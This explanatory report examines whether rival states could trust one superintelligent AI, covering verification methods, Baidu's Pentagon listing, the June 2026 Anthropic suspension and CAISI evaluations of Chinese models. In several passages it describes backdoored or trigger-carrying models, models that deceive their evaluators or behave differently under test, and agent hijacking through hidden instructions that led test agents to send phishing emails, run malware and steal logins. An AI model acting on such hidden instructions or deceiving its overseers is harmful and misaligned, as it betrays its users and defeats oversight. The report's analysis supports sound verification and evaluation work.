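# Could rival states rely on one superintelligent AI? Trust and verification between the United States and China

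## What it would mean for rival states to rely on one AI

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. None exists yet. If one country's firms built the first, every other state would have to decide whether to depend on it, build its own or do without, and the decision would be hardest for that country's rivals. The United States and China are the obvious example. In September 2026, the Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* described them as the makers of the world's most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind. American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence,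 as IANS reported in *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). The two governments' new dialogue on superintelligence therefore does not necessarily concern superintelligence as defined here.

AI developers make models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights by training, a long automatic process that adjusts them little by little to improve the program's results as it works through enormous amounts of data, or attempts tasks and receives scores. Nobody can tell everything a model will do by reading its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, study it and alter it. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while the leading American firms keep those of their strongest models to themselves and sell access over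 the internet.

If an American laboratory announced a superintelligence and said that it was safe and would serve every government impartially, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to let Chinese ministries, hospitals and power grids depend on it. They would have the word of a company that answers to American law, about a system more capable than any expert they could send to examine it. Officials in Washington would face the same problem if the laboratory were Chinese. Zhipu already wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of recent Chinese statements, and Washington would have no better grounds for confidence in the result. Dong Ting (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes both positions in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. He writes that, from Beijing's perspective,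 nobody can separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies. For Washington, a safety pledge offers little reassurance without outside verification, even if it is sincere.

The builder state is the one whose firms or agencies made the AI. The relying state is the rival that has to decide whether to depend on that AI.

### Five claims to check

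Verification, for Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is any process by which states can assess one another's compliance with an agreement. Most of the proposals for AI concern agreements that set limits. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods, from satellite images and customs records to inspections and automatic reports from chips, and all ten serve to detect training runs or data centres that an agreement forbids. A relying state has a different problem. Its officials could know the place and size of every American data centre and still have no idea whether the AI inside would advise them honestly. They would want answers to five questions:

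- Is the model that is running the one that the examiners examined?
- How did the builder train it?
- How does it behave, and whom does it serve?
- Will anyone alter it afterwards?
- Is the checker honest?

The model's identity is the easiest thing to verify. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, provisionally lists among the claims to check that the model on a given set of machines is a specific one that has passed certain tests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a method designed with rival nations in mind. The operator of the machines claims that a certain input produced a certain output. The checker later repeats a selection of these computations on its own hardware, and the outputs should match to the last bit. Rounding made this difficult because AI chips do vast numbers of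 low-precision sums in parallel, which can produce small discrepancies, and a checker who tolerates these gives the operator room to hide modified software. The paper finds that modern systems do give exactly repeatable results, provided that the checker knows the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the chips divide the work and how many requests they process together. This is a real advance, but it requires the builder either to give its rival the weights or to supply a cryptographic proof in place of the repeated computation.

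A developer, or an intruder in the developer's systems, could have trained a loyalty or a hidden trigger into the model that ordinary use would never reveal. An outsider cannot detect this by repeating the training and comparing the results. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, because tiny variations in the arithmetic compound over millions of steps. The outsider can ask for a signed record of the training instead, but must then trust the signer rather than the model, and an attacker who controls the signing system can produce a valid record for a poisoned run.

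*Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to reduce what an outsider has to take on trust. It assumes a malicious trainer who has full control of the scripts, data and storage, and who can collude with the program that generates the proof. The checker relies on a series of hashing steps that take little compute, rather than on the whole compute-intensive run. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data change.) But those steps still depend on a component that provides cryptographic evidence of what happened, and the design also assumes a trusted verifier, which is the hardest assumption to meet between the United States and China.

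The tools are weakest on the question a rival cares about most, which is whom the system serves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), judged that the available techniques for reading a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify them to another party. That leaves tests of behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Chinese standards bodies take this danger seriously. The analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that deceive their evaluators. Experiments can measure how often examiners find hidden behaviour, but even a better test would leave open what "impartial" means. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents that write software together with mathematical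 proofs of its correctness, states the general problem as "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it." Once the code and the proofs have passed, trust rests entirely on the specification, the statement of what the software is supposed to do, and nobody can prove that a specification is adequate. An American and a Chinese official might agree on every measurement of a model's answers about Taiwan and still disagree about whether those answers were fair.

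A clean result in March is weak evidence about the system in June, because the builder can retrain the model, replace it or change its standing instructions. Dong concludes that a one-off certificate is not enough, and suggests tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Technically, this mostly means repeating the identity check for as long as the reliance lasts. It is harder politically, since the builder would need a rival's consent, or at least a rival's inspection, each time it improved its own product. The records also would not prevent the builder from switching the service off.

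The relying state depends on someone else for all of these answers. The UN board notes that it is hard to find a third-party auditor whom all sides trust, and neither country can offer one now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed independent evaluators with continuing access inside the laboratories, but Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, objects that these would solve the problem inside the laboratory but not between strategic rivals. Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao says the current rules give independent outsiders no continuing role during development. A relying state that asked for the American government's assessment might get the company's secondhand, since IANS describes Washington as dependent on the firms' assurances. Checking software has the same problem. The system in *Zero-Trust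 Formal Methods* uses agents from a single family of models, and the paper names adding a second family as an improvement. If only an AI can examine a superintelligence, the relying state must also ask who built that AI.

### What access gives away

Developers usually give outside evaluators only "black-box access", the term Harack (2026) uses in *AI Verification*. The evaluators can ask questions and read the replies but cannot inspect the training data, the algorithms or the weights. Deeper access would support much stronger conclusions, but an examiner who copied the weights would have the entire system. Even replies can reveal something valuable. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the charge groundless, The Straits Times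 reported.

This conflict is an instance of a general problem in arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on the work of political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control treaties are so rare when arms races are so costly. They argued that the monitoring needed to prove a state's compliance may also reveal enough to make it vulnerable to attack. Researchers call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two conditions that make it worse. Inspectors must look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look reveals more when the technology is used throughout an economy and an army.

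AI in general does badly on both counts, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on building superintelligence, because such a project would be enormous and easy to distinguish, and no economy depends on a system nobody has finished. The second reason would not apply to a shared system. Once banks and ministries rely on it, inspecting how it runs would bring inspectors close to everything they do with it. The relying state would also risk exposing its secrets, since its questions would pass through machines the builder might control.

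Cryptography offers a partial solution. Two parties agree on code for a check, and one runs it on its private data. The other learns only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this with data from several organisations. Code has an advantage over a human inspector because both sides can read all of it beforehand, while an inspector remembers whatever he happens to see. The checker's test questions must also stay secret, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a builder who has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

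It is less clear how well this would hold between great powers. The demonstration drew on a family of methods that includes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields data during use. Its makers designed it for commerce, and Harack warns against counting on it to survive a determined American or Chinese attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that spend billions of dollars to subvert the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that avoiding leaks that endanger security has been politically crucial to verification in the past, so states have good reason to insist on stronger protection.

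### How far a check moves a doubtful state

If a check overcomes these obstacles and finds no problems, the relying state still has to decide what to conclude from this. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

A sound shared system is worth 4 to a state. Keeping its own, weaker system is worth 2. Relying on a compromised system, one that secretly serves the builder, costs it 10. If *p* is the chance of compromise, relying is the better choice when

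4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* > 2,

which holds when *p* is below 1 in 7, or 14.3%. Now add a test that catches 60% of compromised systems and raises no false alarms.

A state that begins with a 10% suspicion that the AI is compromised would expect 100 of 1,000 imaginary systems to be compromised and 900 to be sound. The test catches 60 of the compromised systems and passes the other 40, along with all 900 sound ones. A clean result therefore lowers the state's suspicion to 40 in 940, or 4.3%, and the state relies on the AI. A second state begins with a 50% suspicion, so it expects 500 compromised systems, of which the test misses 200. The same clean result leaves its suspicion at 200 in 700, or 28.6%, and it refuses to rely on the AI.

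| Suspicion before the test | Suspicion after a clean result | Decision | Share of compromised systems that a test must catch before the state relies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | relies | none: it would rely without a test |
| 20% | 9.1% | relies | more than 33% |
| 50% | 28.6% | refuses | more than 83% |
| 90% | 78.3% | refuses | more than 98% |

The state that started at 10% was already below the threshold, so only a failed test could have changed its mind. A clean result from this test would persuade only states that start between 14.3% and 29.4% to rely on the AI. Checks are therefore most useful for moderately suspicious states, and there is no reason to expect Washington or Beijing to start in that range.

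Two changes to the example make states less willing to rely on the superintelligence. The first is to raise the loss from relying on a compromised system from 10 to 100, which seems closer to what governments fear. The threshold then drops to 1.9%, and the state at 4.3% also refuses. The second is to let a state doubt the checker. With the loss back at 10, a test that catches 90% of compromised systems would lower the suspicion of the state that began at 50% to 9.1%, and it would rely. But if that state thinks there is a one in ten chance that the checker passes every system, the test effectively catches only 81%, the state's suspicion after a clean result is 16%, and it refuses again.

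Even in the most favourable case, the test leaves a 4.3% risk that the relying state has to take on trust. The state also has to trust the 60% detection rate. Experimenters can estimate such a rate by planting faults in models and counting how many the examiners find, but a system cleverer than the examiners may conceal its faults better than any model they practised on.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman apply the same kind of reasoning to whether to build a superintelligence at all. They grant the assumptions of those who want the United States to race: that the first state with a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a race is ruinous even for the leader. A nuclear-armed rival that sees its deterrent about to fail has a reason to strike early. A system able to overwhelm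 armies is as dangerous to its makers as to their rivals if the makers lose control of it. If they keep control, the few people in charge hold power at home that no court or parliament could check.

If this is right, each state would rather nobody built a superintelligent AI than build one alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects a race. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so reassurance doesn't help.

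Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. Their text implies 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is the better choice whenever *q* exceeds 1 in 9. Because this threshold is so low, they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still suffice. They add that the threshold falls further as the race gets worse compared with restraint.

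The required confidence is low partly because the table treats being left behind as hardly worse than racing. If the payoff for being left behind were −10 instead of 0, each state would need to be 58% sure of the other's cooperation. An official who expected to win the race and keep control of the result would reject these payoffs and face a prisoner's dilemma again. The low threshold also doesn't carry over to a shared system, because greater danger from a compromised superintelligence makes a state demand better checks before relying on one, whereas greater danger from a race makes it more willing to accept imperfect checks on a ban.

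Katzke and Futerman conclude that a lack of political will is a larger obstacle to a ban than technical difficulty. They quote Allan Krass, who wrote about verifying nuclear arms control in 1985. Krass argued that verification can never be more than "a tool to aid in the implementation of a process", and that the process works only if both sides recognise that the arms race is futile and dangerous and are willing to do something about it.

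Both sides show some recognition of this kind, but less will to act on it. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though jacquesthibs notes that it did not call for slowing down. That month Trump agreed with Xi Jinping that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

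### Whether the machinery can come before trust

Dong appears to say the opposite of Krass. He argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should build the technical means of checking AI now, while trust is scarce, and so reduce the need for trust. The usual advice is to rebuild trust first and then cooperate, but he thinks that "the order is wrong". He points to Cold War arms control, which used seismic monitoring, satellite imagery and on-site inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

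Many people hold the view that Dong is attacking. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times after the September talks that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, agrees with Dong. She wants a pact designed for a world without trust, in which cheating is easy enough to detect and harmful enough to the cheater that each side is better off complying. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), proposes only that each side see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears.

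Krass, however, asked for a shared recognition of danger rather than trust, and two governments can have that while each believes the worst of the other. On this point he and Dong are compatible, and the history in Harack and colleagues gives Dong some support. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of how to verify it. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample, since it has no verification protocol. The great powers accepted it partly because they thought secret violations would hardly threaten their security, but nobody expects them to think the same about superintelligence.

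Disagreement remains about what is holding up progress. Dong wants engineers to go first, but the equipment he has in mind needs government permission before it can go into a data centre, and Beijing has its own reason to withhold that permission. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests a way for the technical and political work to proceed together. States would develop inspection methods that protect secrets and set up an initial, incomplete system with legal authority and precedents behind it, so that they could close its gaps quickly if the political will emerged.

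Even there, each side must trust that the other has not rigged the instruments. Dong wants the two sides to design the checks jointly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise calls for mutually trusted research on the verification mechanisms. It also calls for governments to turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. That seems feasible for the claim that a certain model is running on certain machines, but nobody has yet specified what to measure to check that a superintelligence would serve China as faithfully as it serves the United States.

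## Baidu and the unequal trust between American and Chinese firms

Baidu, a large AI company that runs China's largest search engine, joined the American-led Partnership on AI in 2018 on the basis of shared principles rather than inspections. Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership in 2016 to work out good practice for AI. It announced Baidu's admission on 16 October, according to Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* (2018). The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology already belonged, as WARC noted, so Baidu was the first member from mainland China rather than the first Chinese member.

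The Partnership on AI's announcement said that members believe in and "endeavor to uphold" a set of tenets, including accountability to a broad range of stakeholders and protection of people's privacy and security. In return, Baidu's AI specialists could join the working groups, which then covered labour and the economy, safety-critical uses of AI, and fairness and transparency. The announcement mentions no inspection of members' systems and no penalty for ignoring the tenets. Other members could hear Baidu's views on safety, but had to trust that its products reflected those views.

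Baidu joined when Washington was accusing Beijing of stealing American technology and China had banned some of Baidu's new partners, as CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI* pointed out. Baidu left within two years. Knight (2020) reported the departure on 18 June 2020 in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*. The Partnership's director said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume membership in 2021.

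That explanation looks weak given the sums. The Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 for-profit members. If those members had supplied all of it, they would have paid an average of about $350,000 each, or roughly 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. But companies under pressure do cut small expenses, and Baidu said it was discussing renewal. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told Knight that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined, and no other Chinese company had followed. An outsider cannot tell which reason weighed more. Nothing in the membership terms would have produced evidence about Baidu's systems that a suspicious government could use later.

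### Baidu on the Pentagon's list

Baidu has since made part of its technology much easier to examine. On 30 June 2025 it published the weights of ten models in its ERNIE 4.5 family under a licence that permits commercial use, so an American company can run them on machines with no connection to Baidu. The company still cannot see how Baidu trained the models or rule out hidden behaviour, but it controls which model is running and whether anyone alters that model.

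This did not keep Baidu off a US government blacklist. Congress requires the Defense Department to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. On 13 February 2026, while Trump was preparing to meet Xi, the department posted a version that included Baidu. It withdrew the list minutes later without explanation, as Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported. The department later said it had taken the list down to review it for updates, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military*. On 8 June, the month after the two leaders met, the department published a new version that again included Baidu.

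The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) makes the public case against Baidu in two sentences. According to the notice, Baidu is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. It also contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates its industry. The notice is more specific about some other companies, linking the security firm Qihoo 360 to the Ministry of State Security and the screen maker BOE to the Chinese army. Baidu's entry mentions neither the army nor the intelligence services, and describes nothing that Baidu has done. The department may have classified evidence, but Baidu could not respond to it without seeing it.

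Baidu replied that the Chinese military neither owns nor controls it and that the company does not contribute to military-civil fusion, as Telecompaper's *Baidu rejects U.S. 'Chinese Military Company' designation as unjustified* reported. The immediate penalties are modest. The Pentagon may not contract with listed companies directly, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties. Since 30 June 2026 it also may not contract with anyone who lobbies for them. Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban* reported that all of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists had withdrawn.

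Alibaba's case is the best guide to Baidu's prospects, because the notice lists the two companies on the same grounds. Alibaba says it gave the Pentagon detailed evidence and answered its questions but never received a reply, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist*. Alibaba sued in June. CNA's *Chinese genetic firm Novogene sues US over military designation* reported that in late October a judge granted a preliminary injunction barring the government from denying the company Pentagon contracts. The biotechnology company WuXi AppTec had won an injunction in August. That same month, an appeals court sent the drone maker DJI's case back to a lower court after finding merit in its argument that the unclassified record did not show that it contributed to China's defence industry. The phone maker Xiaomi got off the list in 2021 by suing. Baidu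 said in June that it would "use all options available", but CNA's early November account of the legal challenges mentions no suit by Baidu.

These rulings are evidence that American courts will sometimes protect a Chinese company from the American military. They also expose a weakness in the listing procedure as a means of verification. The memory-chip maker CXMT says it spent more than a year supplying information. According to CXMT's account in The Indian Express' *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, the Pentagon published a notice in February that it would remove the company, withdrew the notice the same day, and in June kept CXMT on the list without adequately explaining the change. If that account is right, a company cannot know what evidence would satisfy the Pentagon. Zhang and Tao's (2026) *CXMT sues US Defense Department over blacklist to protect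 business interests*, in the state-run Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua as saying that the practice serves "tech hegemony".

### What the two states can demand

The main Western objection to Chinese companies is legal. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty extends, especially whether it covers business done abroad. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company that received an improper demand would have little chance of resisting it in public.

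How much this matters to a customer depends on how they use the model. If a British hospital sends questions to a model on Baidu's servers, Baidu has the questions and could be forced to hand them over. If the hospital downloads ERNIE and runs it on its own machines, Baidu receives nothing. The remaining danger is that an agency made Baidu put something into the weights before publishing them. That would be much harder to detect, but also much harder to aim at a particular hospital.

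Political censorship is a different kind of complaint, because the requirement behind it is public. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. Testers can measure some of the effects, as American government examiners have done. The censorship may not matter to a customer who wants help with chemistry, but a customer who wants advice on Taiwan has good reason to avoid the model, even if Baidu has been completely honest about the censorship.

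American law also gives Washington considerable power to obtain data from companies. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant demand data that a provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, let intelligence agencies compel American providers to help them collect foreigners' communications. A special court approved the general procedures, but the agencies did not need a warrant for each foreign target.

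An American company can contest a government demand before an independent judge. This is an advantage over the Chinese system, but it protects Americans better than it protects foreigners. An official in Beijing whose ministry used an American model would have little reason to expect an American judge to protect the ministry from American intelligence agencies.

### Standards and the June suspension

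Dong, who distrusts evaluations based on closed American models, also objects that the decision to class a model as dangerous relies mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. When a model is certified as safe for release, he adds, outsiders may not learn whether the developer alone assessed it. Selected institutions then get access, and he thinks the selection follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. He accepts that the dangers are real, but argues that the language of safety is also used to shut out competitors, so outsiders cannot tell the two purposes apart.

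Two months before Dong's article appeared, the American government had given him a strong example. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is meant for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, although the order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted.

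Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

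The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed the release of Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it withdrew all the restrictions, which had lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release and to assign research teams to keep its models from conflicting with government priorities. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

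Early government testing is a sensible safety measure that many people worried about AI have asked for. But a relying state would notice that the builder state could stop the service within hours, against the company's wishes and without giving a reason. It would also notice how Lutnick described the settlement. A model that has to be aligned with American interests may still be a good product, but its maker will struggle to present it as impartial between the United States and China.

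The June order mattered to Beijing mainly as a precedent, because Chinese companies had little access to lose. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the exclusion to any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, including to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore. Anthropic justified the rule on the grounds that the law can force such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

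### Countries outside both camps

The order was a bigger shock to America's allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for citizens of Britain or any other ally. A British or Japanese government that had planned to rely on American AI learned that its alliance with the United States did not guarantee access.

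Public trust in the United States and China to regulate AI was already low in other countries. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. The survey included more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* reports that in the median country 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

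These figures measure trust in governments to regulate AI, which is narrower than trust in American or Chinese AI. Someone may think that Washington regulates too little and still be content with an American chatbot. Pew also did not survey China, and it did the fieldwork a year before the June order. Still, the poll does not support the idea that the rest of the world agrees America is the trustworthy party. If a shared system needed a checker acceptable to third countries, neither government would be an obvious choice.

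Some third countries deal with both sides. Singapore's government has signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, while its national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages, released in 2025, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A small state can hedge this way because it does not expect to win the race and because it would still have one supplier if it lost the other, which would not be the case if there were only one superintelligence.

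### Law, conduct and allegiance

Americans have some good reasons to trust a Chinese company less than one of their own, the strongest being the difference in law. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026 (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have defied its army and taken it to court. Perhaps none received such a demand, or perhaps some objected in private, but a foreign customer can judge only by what is public.

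Beijing would be less impressed by this example. A federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026), though the company has asked for a rehearing. One of the two uses that Anthropic refused was the surveillance of *Americans*. The dispute shows that an American company will resist its government on behalf of its fellow citizens, but a Chinese ministry could infer almost nothing from it about how the company would treat China.

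The American side compares less favourably on conduct. Baidu has published models whose internals a rival can inspect, while the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. The public record also describes closer cooperation between Anthropic and American agencies than the Pentagon alleges between Baidu and Chinese agencies. That is partly because American companies announce such arrangements and Chinese companies often do not, so the record does not show that Baidu is more independent than Anthropic.

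Other rules depend on allegiance. The June order excluded people by nationality, including employees whose work Anthropic knew well. Anthropic's own rule excludes customers by ownership. Such rules are crude but not irrational when nobody can detect hidden loyalty directly, because nationality and ownership roughly indicate whom a person or company might have to obey. However, good behaviour cannot change the result, so a Chinese-owned company with a spotless record stays excluded until its owners sell.

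For a rival willing to look at evidence, the useful kind is evidence that a compromised company would be less likely to provide than an honest one. Baidu's denial that it serves the army is very weak evidence, because Baidu would also deny it if it were true. Publishing weights is better evidence, because a company that had planted something in them would risk an examiner finding it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of honest companies publish their weights and 30% of compromised ones do. A state that initially put the chance of compromise at 50% should lower it to 33% when a company publishes. On the payoffs used in the last section, the state would then rely on the system after a clean result from a test that catches more than 67% of compromised systems. Without publication, the test would have to catch more than 83%.

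A Chinese company has other ways to improve its standing. It can encourage foreign customers to run its models on their own machines, which keeps their data out of reach of the National Intelligence Law. It can invite the replicable third-party tests that Dong recommends, preferably by examiners from several countries, and it can challenge a designation in an American court, as Alibaba did. An American company could promise to notify foreign customers before withdrawing its model, or deposit a working copy in a neutral country.

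The American promises would be hard to keep. The licence requirement that Commerce lifted on 30 June had covered any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the two models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A deposit abroad would therefore depend on Washington's consent. Baidu likewise cannot promise that Beijing will never make demands of it, but Beijing cannot recall a copy of ERNIE that already runs on a server in Ohio. American companies could give a similar assurance by publishing their strongest models, though they would be giving away their most valuable product. The US government would probably object, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, and it had suspended Fable because it feared that people might get round its safeguards.

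## American government tests of Chinese AI models

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the American government can download and test the model without permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done so repeatedly since 2025. CAISI is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for American measurement standards. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It also tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI's tasks include assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition in AI.

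### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally. DeepSeek therefore never saw the questions and could not substitute a better-behaved model during the tests.

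The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. It considers an agent hijacked when the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, such as an email, instead of its user's instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and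 stole login details. NIST reported that when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. American officials decided which Communist Party narratives counted as "inaccurate and misleading," and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of them as the American models did.

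Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI was more cautious, warning, according to MeriTalk, that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other. Lutnick's conclusion also extends well beyond the three Chinese models tested, which all came from one company. If it were right, it would give China an equally good reason to avoid American AI.

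### What changed in later evaluations

In 2026, Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models. The second, published in December 2025, evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2025) measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the model's answers agreed with, and found the model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. The scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's from September because CAISI had since added questions.

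The third report concerned DeepSeek V4 Pro. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability as a Chinese model. On its scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

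The eight-month gap is an average over five fields that CAISI selected and weighted equally, and it varies widely by subject. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek tied at 96% on one mathematics competition, so a customer who mainly wanted mathematics would find hardly any gap. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%.

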